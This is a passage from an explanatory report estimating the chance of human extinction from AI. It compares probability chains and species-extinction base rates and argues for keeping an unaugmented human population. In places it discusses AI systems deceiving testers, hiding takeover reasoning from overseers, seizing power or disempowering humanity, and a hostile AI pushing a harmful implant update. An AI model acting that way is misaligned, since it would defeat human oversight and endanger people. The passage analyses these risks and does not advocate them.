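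RAND's first condition, that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, is also doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of an AI's industrial growth, and an AI that covered the land with factories could cause extinction without aiming for it. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios are all attacks, so they don't cover this case.

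The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a good reason to expect some people to survive a war, a terrorist attack or a failed bid for power by an AI not much stronger than humanity. It is a much weaker reason to expect survivors once a superintelligence has uncontested control and centuries to act. Survival would then depend mostly on the AI's goals, which Greenblatt and his critics were debating.

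### Five things that would have to go wrong

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step towards extinction doesn't automatically support the whole path. For example, a study might show that AI systems deceive their testers without showing that people would fail to stop them. Optimists often put this point in terms of probability, noting that a chain of uncertain steps can be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely.

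One essayist did this in 2025, in a long reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay gives five ways humanity could escape, with a probability for each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance of disaster left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
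| Researchers solve alignment by better methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the chance that the new escape fails. The final result is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

The 2.6% is the chance that misaligned AI kills *or disempowers* everyone, so the chance of extinction is lower. If a quarter of such disasters ended in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates for takeovers, it would be about 0.65%, not far from the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the essayist adds about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI, which brings the total to roughly 10%. The essayist doesn't find this reassuring, and guesses that even 2.6% is close to the risk of dying in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never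 driven before.

The two alignment steps contribute most to the low result. The essayist expects ordinary training to work because developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They can put a model in many unfamiliar situations and correct its behavior, whereas evolution never prepared people for contraception. If training isn't enough, researchers can run the same model repeatedly, read its written reasoning, and test whether it takes fake opportunities to seize power. They can also use AI to help with the research.

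The essayist bases the fourth escape on the idea that an AI able to take over the world will have weaker predecessors with similar goals. Some of these would probably try something terrible and fail, and people would respond as they did to Chernobyl, after which some countries turned against nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of killing everyone won't make clumsy mistakes. They say the visible disasters will come from much weaker systems, so people may learn the wrong lesson. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, the big AI companies might call for limits on everyone else and carry on themselves. The essayist doubts that companies could carry on after an attack that killed millions.

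The fifth escape is the least promising. John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have conquered the world from a computer terminal, and a superintelligence might need experiments it couldn't run in secret. The essayist first gave this escape a 30% chance of saving humanity, then cut it to 20% after learning that an advanced AI might run on a home computer. The change raised the final estimate of the risk that humanity doesn't survive from 2.3% to 2.6%.

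Multiplying this many probabilities together can easily make the result too low. People who can't picture a step clearly tend to give it a probability near 50%, so the answer depends on how many steps they list. Five steps at 50% give about 3%, and ten give about 0.1%. The essayist's two steps for alignment together imply a 91% chance that a superintelligence would be safe enough. Someone asked for that chance directly might well say 70%, which would make the final result 8.6%.

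A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and its safeguards may share weaknesses. The essayist's separate 8% covers the other routes, and the conditional probabilities are meant to account for shared weaknesses. They do so only if the essayist gave better methods a 70% chance while imagining that ordinary training had already failed, which would mean alignment is harder than the essayist expects.

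### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues use a similar method and reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They name four ways humanity could survive: technical plateau (the science stalls), cultural plateau (a ban), alignment (AI has goals that lead it to spare people) and oversight (people catch and disable dangerous systems). They compare these to coins that humanity tosses in turn until one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails, which has a 6.25% chance if the coins are fair.

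The probability of each route to survival has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes failed, because one failure can make the next more likely. For example, if a ban fails because companies and countries are racing one another, the same race leaves less time for work on alignment and oversight.

When one safeguard succeeds, it can make another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody pushes for a ban on AI research. Ten years later, a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have stopped the research in time.

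They see serious problems with every survival story. A plateau in AI capability just above today's level might not help, because millions of AI systems no smarter than people could still be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. A ban would have to hold for thousands of years, even though every country would have a reason to break it. Accidents have turned people against airships and nuclear power, but no such reaction has lasted nearly that long.

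Alignment doesn't require an AI to love humanity. One that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people alone. But if it flew off into space, its developers would build another that was more useful to them, and they would keep trying until they had a system whose goals involved something on Earth.

If survival depends on people overseeing AI, small yearly risks add up. If oversight kept the risk of humanity's destruction to 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 7% by 2100 but 63% over a thousand years. This explains part of the difference between the estimates of Cappelen and colleagues, who look a few thousand years ahead, and those of forecasters who stop at 2100.

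Their examples show how widely reasonable-sounding assumptions can vary. The last column below, added for this report, gives the chance of destruction if the technical plateau is certain not to happen.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Without a technical plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
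| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 24% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%. They put the chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

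They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who puts it much lower is unreasonably confident. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still has to expect alignment or oversight to work at least 75% of the time to keep the total below 5%. The essayist gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving, so the remaining safeguards must work more than 94% of the time to keep the total below 5%. In the essayist's figures, they work about 97% of the time, mostly because alignment is given a 91% chance of working, slightly more than the strong optimist in the table assumes.

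This is a good challenge to the 2.6%, but it doesn't show that every tiny estimate is wrong. The 5% covers near-extinction and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, over thousands of years. If a quarter of those disasters killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 1.25%, and only part of that risk would fall before 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% could be consistent with that. The 5% also depends on Cappelen and colleagues' judgement that each survival story faces serious problems. An optimist can dispute that judgement for one story without claiming near-certainty about the others.

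### What the progress of 2026 has changed

The argument that AI progress will plateau has lost the most support. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* said that language models showed no sign of the exponential gains of 2022 and 2023, and that many researchers doubted the prevailing method would ever lead to AI of general human ability. AI has since advanced very quickly, especially in mathematics and programming, which makes a plateau within the next few decades less likely. A plateau at some higher level remains possible, but it might come too late to prevent a takeover.

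The year's developments could make a ban either more or less likely. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei saying in 2024 that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph" that people like him believed in. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that the warnings had reached the mainstream. That partly removes one obstacle to a ban, the lack of agreement that AI is dangerous. But more capable AI is worth more to the companies and governments that would have to give it up, and societies find it harder to do without. Cappelen and colleagues feared that this dependence would create points of no return.

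Some of the evidence for alignment and oversight has also become dated as AI has advanced. The essayist argued in 2025 that models' written reasoning showed no serious thoughts of taking over, and that the models weren't yet clever enough to hide such thoughts. This evidence becomes less reassuring as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. The essayist also hoped for a period of years in which AI that only answers questions could help researchers prepare for AI that acts by itself. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so much of that period may be over.

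Optimists can reply that their case never depended on a plateau. If the essayist's 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence falls to zero, the final estimate rises only from 2.6% to 2.9%. In the table, the estimate for the believer in alignment also rises modestly, from 21.6% to 24%, but the strong optimist's risk goes up tenfold. Stronger models can also do more of the alignment research, and each new generation is a test of whether the training methods still work.

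How informative those tests are depends on whether AI that behaves well while people can correct it will still behave well when they can't. The essayist thinks it probably will, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly won't. Someone who gave alignment even odds but kept the essayist's other original figures would put the risk at about 14%, more than five times the essayist's estimate. Survival with humanity still in control would remain by far the most likely result on that path.

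## What the extinction of other species says about human odds

Over 99% of all the species that have ever existed are extinct, a figure that *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) takes from the palaeontologist David Raup. People sometimes argue from this that humans will probably die out too, but the figure has no time horizon. Similarly, a healthy thirty-year-old can learn almost nothing about their chance of dying this year from the fact that everyone born in 1800 is dead.

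### From a species' lifetime to its risk per century

The average lifespan of a species is a more useful number. May (2012), in *Q&A*, gives Raup's estimates of about a million years for mammals and 5 to 10 million for marine invertebrates. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives an average of 2.3 million years for North American mammals of the past 66 million years, based on more than 3,000 fossil species.

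If the risk is constant, a species that lasts a million years on average has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any given year, or about 0.01% per century. With an average lifetime of 2.3 million years, the chance per century is about 0.004%. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which is 0.02% per species.

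Even a risk this small finishes off nearly every species eventually. At 0.01% per century, the chance of having died out grows like this:

| Time that passes | Chance that the species has died out |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | 1% |
| 1 million years | 63% |
| 10 million years | 99.995% |

So a species that will almost certainly die out one day can still be almost certain to survive the next hundred years. The fossil record covers hundreds of millions of years, long enough for small risks of extinction to add up to 99%.

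Fossils give some support to the assumption of constant risk. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* describes a pattern that the biologist Leigh Van Valen found in them, now called the law of constant extinction. Within the same ecological setting, a group's chance of dying out in the next period doesn't depend on its age. *Homo sapiens* is therefore neither overdue for extinction nor protected by its youth.

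Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because there are so many of us, we live almost everywhere and we eat almost anything. *Extinction of the human species* adds that people can learn about a threat and respond to it. But we have large bodies and long generations, which sometimes go with higher risk, and our closest relatives didn't last especially long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a median of about 620,000 years for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

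All of these figures are far below the forecasts for AI. The superforecasters' median forecast of a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was low by the standards of the field, but it was still about fifty times what the 0.01% rate implies for the same period. Anyone who thinks the ordinary rate applies to this century should consider even the superforecasters' figure much too high.

### Extinctions in which a lineage survived

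Some of the extinctions behind these rates are what biologists call pseudo-extinctions, in which a species disappears by evolving into another. May gives the example of the horse, whose ancestor *Eohippus* gradually changed into today's animal through a series of forms with different names. Each earlier form is extinct, but the lineage never ended.

Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, worked out how such cases affect the numbers. Palaeontologists mostly identify species by their shape, so they record an extinction whenever a shape disappears. The rate they measure is the sum of three others:

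recorded extinction rate = rate of dying out without descendants + rate of changing into one new species + rate of splitting into two new species

Evolutionary trees of living species, built largely from DNA, can be used to estimate only the first rate. Silvestro and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate in nine groups of animals and plants and found significant differences in six. For the cat-like carnivores, such as cats and hyenas, the two methods' rates of species formation and extinction differed by a factor of 3 to 18. The methods agreed for bears, penguins and the dog family, in which new species had mostly branched off from a parent species that survived.

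The right correction could therefore be zero or very large, and nobody knows which applies to humans. If, to use an invented figure, half of all recorded mammal extinctions were really replacements, the chance of the lineage dying out would fall from 0.01% to 0.005% per century.

The distinction matters especially for augmentation. Suppose that over several thousand years everyone's descendants become so heavily modified that their skeletons look like those of another species. A future palaeontologist would record the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, even though no disaster had happened and every generation had raised the next. Whether humanity had survived would depend on the species concept used. Such cases belong in the base rate for the risk that augmentation will replace humanity, but not in the one for the risk that everyone will die. If some people stayed unaugmented while the others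 became a separate species, that would be budding, and the original species would still exist.

### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Humanity's own history gives another way to limit the risk, without relying on averages for other animals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia, which are about 195,000 years old. If the risk of extinction in any year is *m*, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about

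exp(−200,000*m*)

A high risk would make such a long survival very unlikely. To find the risk that gives only a 10% chance of lasting that long, set the expression equal to 0.1:

*m* = ln(10) ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.303 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 1 in 87,000

With a one-in-a-million chance of surviving instead of 10%, the answer is about 1 in 14,000. Starting from older fossils tightens both limits.

| Starting point | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Same risk per century | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
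|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, so the real risk could be far lower. A yearly risk of one in a billion would also fit the same history.

The limits also agree with what geologists know about particular disasters. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. The 18 mass extinctions of the past 541 million years occurred, on average, about 30 million years apart. Very large volcanic eruptions are more common, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but they don't seem to kill everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South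 Africa that thrived before and after it.

Our own survival may be misleading evidence, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can do this calculation. Every species that does it will therefore find that it has survived. This effect is called observer selection, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how badly it could bias their estimate.

In the simplest model, a species has the same chance each year of developing the ability to study its past. Suppose this would take a million years on average, but species typically die out after a thousand. Nearly all would die out first, and the few that developed the ability would do so after about a thousand years, so their histories would be short. A history of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high risk of extinction. In this model, observer selection weakens the limits on extinction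 risk by no more than a factor of two.

The method fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 200,000 years. Every species able to ask the question would then have survived that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (they say 1 in 200 million, but exp(−20) is smaller than that). It would be odd to accept that much luck in survival but rule out any chance of science developing early. The timing of such advances also seems to vary, since some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

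In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used humanity's age to estimate how much longer it will last. He assumed that we live at a random point in our species' history, which gives a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of that history is over. If 2.5% is over, the future will be 39 times as long as the past, and if 97.5% is over, it will be one thirty-ninth as long. With a past of 200,000 years, humanity therefore has a 95% chance of lasting between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The main objection is that the assumption makes sense only for someone who knows nothing else about the case. For a woman on her hundredth birthday, the same formula gives a 95% chance of living between 2.6 and 3,900 more years. Someone with a specific reason to think this century is unusually dangerous, or unusually safe, shouldn't treat it as a random one.

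Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to natural risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Humans have a 200,000-year record of surviving volcanoes and asteroids, but no record of surviving superintelligence. The limits don't cover nuclear weapons either. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, Kennedy's lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times the loosest limit in the table.

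The long record therefore shows that any serious extinction risk this century must come almost entirely from things people have made, though we can't use it to estimate how large that risk is.

### When a more capable species arrives

Background rates can suddenly stop applying to a species. Many of the large animals people met as they spread around the world had long records of survival, and the calculation above would have given reassuring results for them too. In his 2023 essay *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects such cases to see what they imply for AI. According to his figures, half of the species of megafauna (very large land animals) and two-thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species) died out shortly after people arrived.

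Smaller animals did much better. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* uses a list of 351 mammal species that have died out in the past 126,000 years, from all causes. Around 5,000 species are alive today, so that is a loss of about 7%. *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* estimates that the island had about 250 mammal species when people arrived and has lost at least 30, or 12%.

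"Shortly after" also covers about 36,000 years here, the period over which the megafauna extinctions in Freitas-Groff's data took place. Spread evenly over that period, the loss of half the species is only about 0.2% per century. Some places lost species faster, but a forecast for the next fifty years still depends heavily on how one converts human time into AI time.

Human activity has continued to push up the extinction rate. At the background rate, about nine of the 29,400 species in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* would be expected to die out in 150 years, but about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900.

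Other human species may be the closest match to our position. A commenter on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that people facing AI would be more like Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths, because the two sides would compete for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff replied that humans had perhaps caused the extinction of one of about 18 *Homo* species (roughly 6%). He considered the Neanderthals the most likely case and found the evidence for *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from an Indonesian island, rather weak. He thought climate change had caused most of the other extinctions, and he didn't count species that disappeared by interbreeding with ours.

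But dividing by 18 understates the rate, because several of those species died out long before *Homo sapiens* existed. In *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, van Holstein and Foley (2024) estimate when each species appeared and vanished. Their main analysis includes six species of *Homo* other than ours. Two had died out by about a million years ago. The other four were still alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, roughly 330,000 years ago, and all four are now extinct. The rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, depending on which species one counts and how many of the extinctions one blames on people.

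Researchers still dispute what caused those extinctions. van Holstein and Foley found that *Homo* species died out at a higher rate when there were fewer hominin species overall, a pattern they hadn't seen reported in any other group. They suggest that a single inventive species replaced several older ones at about the same time, as *Homo sapiens* may have done, or that the climate killed the older species while *Homo sapiens* was so adaptable that it left no room for new ones to evolve. They couldn't rule out that climate alone produced the pattern.

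On islands, a newcomer can endanger birds without being clever. Freitas-Groff estimates from earlier research that each species of mammal predator that people introduce raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters had no measurable effect. How an animal gets its food seems to matter more here than its general ability. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring control, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

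Most species that have lived alongside people have survived, but many are in a bad state. People now use about half of the Earth's land, and the wildlife populations that researchers track have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of gorillas, which aren't extinct but whose future depends more on human decisions than on anything gorillas do. If AI treats people as people have treated other animals, extinction is much less likely than loss of control, and may also be much less likely than mass death.

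### Turning the cases into a probability

Freitas-Groff's essay won a second prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, held in 2023 for work on AI risk. He asks two questions about each reference class: how often does the event cause extinction, and what share of the available resources does the newcomer end up controlling? His extinction rates for the first fifty years look like this:

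| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% |
| Current AI systems, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0–0.104% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, engineered disease and other known threats | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

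He considers the first class the most informative and gives it the most weight. Its 67% is the share of megafauna genera that people may have wiped out. Most of the lower figures take into account how unusual humans are. If half of megafauna species died out after humans arrived, but the other great apes caused no extinctions, the average across the eight living great ape species is 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. Across about 450 primate species, it is 0.11%.

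Two further choices affect the average. The first is how fast to assume a superhuman AI would change the world. Fifty years after humans evolved, they had probably wiped out no species, so an AI that changed the world at the same pace would cause no extinctions in its first fifty years. But if the pace depends on how much computation a mind has done, AI could fit the whole of human history into those fifty years. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both possibilities.

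The second choice is the kind of average. The usual one gives 6.69%, but a geometric average, which gives very small numbers more influence, gives 0.52%. For example, the usual average of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%, while the geometric average of their odds corresponds to only about 3%. (Another part of the essay gives 8.24% and 0.91% for the same two averages, so the decimals shouldn't be taken seriously.)

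Freitas-Groff combines all the classes and gets a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The underlying rates cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI, so using them for 2070 effectively means assuming that it arrives soon.

His estimates for control of resources are much higher. He expects AI to control between 5% and 60% of the resources that people now have, with averages of roughly 16% to 26%. These estimates draw on humanity's share of the land and on governments' and companies' shares of the economy, among other things. As he explained on the forum, AI could run a large part of the economy while people still decided what it did, so the estimates aren't probabilities of a takeover. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between his figures for extinction and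 control.

### Nine dangerous inventions and no extinctions

The row for inventions comes from a different kind of calculation. People have invented many things that an observer at the time might have feared would end the world, and none has. Freitas-Groff sorts these inventions into distinct categories, and his result matches a count of nine categories.

Nine successes out of nine don't prove that the tenth is safe. To turn the record into a probability, he starts with a standard assumption called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. It works as if, before looking at any history, one had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. The estimate is then the number of extinctions, including the imaginary half, divided by the total number of cases:

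(0.5 + 0) ÷ (1 + 9) = 5%

With *n* safe categories, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*). Counting each threatening invention separately gives many more cases and a risk of about 0.6%.

The estimate depends mostly on the imaginary half-extinction. Starting with a tenth of an extinction and nine-tenths of a survival, the same nine inventions would give 0.1 ÷ 10, or 1%. Starting with a whole extinction and a whole survival would give 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The actual record rules out very little, because even if each category had a 40% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have about a 1% chance of surviving all nine (0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01). Observer selection is a problem here too, since nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone.

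Freitas-Groff suggests treating his 5% as roughly an upper limit, because it leaves out everything else people know, including how long humanity has lasted. That reasoning works for an invention if all we know about it is that it seems threatening. It is less convincing for superintelligence, which could make its own plans and might differ from all nine earlier categories in a way that affects the risk of extinction.

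### The dispute over which cases count

There is good evidence that starting with a base rate generally improves forecasts. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

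Those lessons come from subjects where similar cases are easy to find and forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. For superintelligence, each side can choose the cases that suit it, such as inventions or primates for optimists and megafauna or Neanderthals for pessimists. Forecasters call this reference-class tennis. Yudkowsky has complained that people also use base rates to end a conversation, dismissing any argument about how AI works as a departure from the proper method.

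Another forum commenter found Freitas-Groff's list of reasons to doubt the analogies overwhelming. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would threaten all carbon-based life, which no previous species or invention has done. Other differences favor human survival. People will design the first superhuman AI, or at least the process that trains it, whereas mammoths had no part in designing the humans who hunted them.

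Freitas-Groff accepts that his reference classes are only a starting point, and his final estimates are higher than the ones they produce. He still thinks they are useful because some are more plausible than others, and because they show what someone has to believe to reach a particular estimate. This seems right. The range from 0.11% to 50% within a single class comes almost entirely from whether superintelligence would be more like a typical primate or more like humans, and arguing about that is more productive than arguing about whose analogy is better.

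Base rates can also show how strong the other evidence for an estimate has to be. The usual method is to turn the starting probability into odds, then multiply by how many times likelier the evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it were not. To get from a probability of 4% (odds of 1 to 24) to one of 90% (odds of 9 to 1), for example, that ratio has to be 9 × 24 = 216.

| Starting probability | Strength of evidence needed to reach 10% | Strength needed to reach 90% |
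|---|---|---|
| 0.03%, Freitas-Groff's lowest average | 370 times | 30,000 times |
| 4%, his highest average | 2.7 times | 216 times |
| 50%, megafauna species after humans arrived | Already higher | 9 times |

Raising the estimated chance of extinction from 4% to 10% takes only modest evidence. Much stronger evidence is needed to reach the 90% or more that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim implies. Five independent arguments would be enough if each were three times as likely to look convincing in a world where AI kills everyone as in one where it doesn't, because together they would multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵). But the main arguments for extinction aren't independent, since most of them rely on the claim that training will produce the wrong goals.

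Starting from the megafauna makes 90% much easier to reach, but that starting point already accounts for some of the evidence. The main reason to compare AI to humans instead of to a typical primate is that it would be exceptionally capable and would take resources from everyone else. Someone who chooses the 50% for that reason can't then cite the same capability to raise it to 90%. The rest of the case has to come from evidence outside the animal record, such as evidence about the goals of trained systems.

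## The case for keeping some people unaugmented

Humans, unlike the other species in the fossil record, can plan for their own survival, and one precaution would be to keep an unaugmented backup population. Few writers have argued for this directly. The best case for it draws on people who were mostly arguing for something else, starting with Gyngell, who examined in a 2012 paper how genetic engineering could affect humanity's chances of survival.

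### What helps each child can endanger the species

Before the Industrial Revolution, most peppered moths in England were pale, so birds had trouble seeing them against light-coloured bark and lichen. The few dark moths were easier to spot, and turning them pale would have made each of them safer. Then soot blackened the trees, birds ate more of the pale moths, and over many generations the dark form became common. If someone had already turned every moth pale, there would have been no dark ones to hide on the black trees, and the population would have been more likely to die out.

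Gyngell describes the trade-off in terms borrowed from the study of complex systems such as ant colonies. A population exploits a successful type by letting it spread, and it explores by keeping or producing other types that might do better later. If it exploits too much, it can't adapt when conditions change, and if it explores too much, a type that everyone urgently needs may spread too slowly.

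The right amount of variety depends on the trait. Human cells already have a good way of producing energy, and most changes to it would do harm. Diseases change from one generation to the next, so variety in immune systems is more useful. Gyngell cites evidence that the genome follows this pattern, with more mutation in the regions that control immune responses than in those for basic functions.

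Parents who could choose their children's genes might upset that balance. They might want very different personalities for their children, but Gyngell expects them to agree much more about what makes a good immune system. For example, an unusual receptor on macrophages, a type of white blood cell, gives some people some resistance to HIV. Spreading that version widely would be worthwhile where HIV is common, but where it is rare, people would gain little and some future virus might attack the altered receptor more easily. If parents everywhere chose the same resistance to influenza, tuberculosis and HIV, they could leave the whole population vulnerable to the same new disease.

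In an example with invented figures, parents can choose between two types of immune system, A and B. Existing diseases kill 1% of people with type A and 3% of people with type B. In each generation, there is also a 5% chance that a new virus kills everyone with type A, and a separate 5% chance that another kills everyone with type B.

| What parents choose | Each child's risk of dying from disease | Chance that everyone dies |
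|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 6% | 5% |
| All choose B | 8% | 5% |
| Some choose each | 6% with A, 8% with B | 0.25% |

Type A is better for each child whatever other parents do, but if all parents choose it, extinction is twenty times as likely as in a mixed population. The mixed population's risk stays at 0.25% whether half of all people have type B or only one in a thousand, as long as enough of them survive to rebuild. So a small minority might be enough to protect the species. The protection is much weaker if the two types share a vulnerability. If half of the viruses that could wipe out type A would also wipe out type B, the chance that everyone dies rises to at least 2.5%.

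Gyngell thinks something similar could happen with minds. People who are good at ignoring irrelevant information may do better at school, while people who are bad at it tend to score higher on tests of creativity. Parents might reasonably choose concentration for their own child, but a society probably solves problems better if it has both kinds of people.

These worries apply only to genetic changes that children inherit and that most people adopt. The worry about disease would disappear if scientists could engineer resistance as soon as a new disease appeared. Gyngell says that protecting variety might require limits on which genes parents may choose, if the survival of the species is an important enough goal. But he doesn't endorse such limits. He leaves open whether protecting variety will conflict with parents' choices in practice and how to resolve the conflict if it does. He also thinks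 genetic engineering could make the species safer.

### From variety to unaugmented people

Gyngell never proposes an unaugmented reserve, so that step extends his argument. Keeping variety and keeping unaugmented people are different aims. If clinics offered fifty engineered immune systems instead of one, everybody could be augmented and the population might still be more varied than today's. A small unaugmented group descended from a few families might have very little variety.

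The argument for variety supports keeping some people unaugmented only if augmentations are likely to share weaknesses, which is plausible. Fifty engineered immune systems could all depend on the same mistaken theory of immunity, or come from the same few companies. They would also all be new, whereas the ordinary human body, despite its many known faults, has survived about 200,000 years of changing diseases and climates.

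Unlike a separate reserve, the dark moths lived and bred among the pale ones, so their colour could spread when it became useful. A useful gene couldn't spread from the reserve by breeding if augmented and unaugmented people could no longer have children together. Doctors might still copy the gene into other people, but if they did so too late, the reserve would have to replace the majority.

The argument extends beyond genes. According to Gyngell, a population's ability to adapt depends on variation in traits that its members can pass on, and in humans culture probably contributes more of that variation than genes do. Children can easily pick up the habit of using implants from their parents, even though they don't inherit the implants themselves, so a society in which everyone has the same implant has also lost variety.

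### How augmentation could fail

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Computers with other operating systems kept working. A bad update to a widely used brain implant could similarly disable many users at once, or even kill them, and a hostile AI could send one on purpose. Uploads would be even more exposed, because the fault could affect their whole minds. They could keep spare copies, but someone would have to be left to repair the software and start the copies. Unaugmented people would have no software in them to fail, but they would still be in trouble if people with implants ran all the hospitals and power stations.

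A failure of consciousness would be much harder to notice. Hoel (2022), a neuroscientist, worries in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that an upload could behave exactly like the original person yet experience nothing. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following rules in books. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't know a word of it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, fewer than 18% said such a room understands. Hoel also worked on integrated information theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, which implies that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious.

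Suppose the first person to upload tells her friends that she feels fine. An upload that copied her behaviour exactly would say this whether or not it felt anything, so her friends can't learn from it whether she is conscious. If they upload too, and their friends follow, there could eventually be no conscious people left, without anyone noticing.

Hoel may be too pessimistic. One can doubt that Searle's room understands Chinese and still expect a detailed copy of a brain to be conscious. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Hoel criticises, thinks that consciousness could well exist in computers. But while the question is open, keeping people with ordinary brains is the only safe way to make sure that some consciousness remains. Unlike most backups, they would help only by already being there, because there would be no visible disaster after which they could take over.

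Implants that link brains could cause a related problem. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, some patients behave as if they had two streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that linking two people's brains closely enough could do the reverse and turn two streams into one. Billions of people might merge into one mind, which he says could look more like mass murder than progress. People without the implants would remain separate individuals.

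Augmented people might also depend on machines that could fail. A severe solar flare, for instance, could damage electronics over a wide area. Uploads would stop when their computers did, and people who had used implants since childhood to remember things might be almost helpless without them. Unaugmented people would keep their abilities, but many might still die. Most people today have no implants, but they would soon go hungry if the machines that pump water, make fertiliser and transport food all stopped. To survive this, a group would need to have no implants and to know how to live without other machines.

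Finally, people's values could change even if nothing malfunctioned. The philosopher Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, points out that radical enhancement would alter the standards by which people later judged it. Someone might make twenty small changes to her brain and approve of each one. By the end she might no longer care about her children, and she would see nothing wrong with that. Blackford recommends enhancing gradually, which gives people more chances to stop but also makes the change harder to notice.

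Hoel gives a reason to expect some of these changes to be bad. On some accounts of evolution, a gene for helping others can spread if

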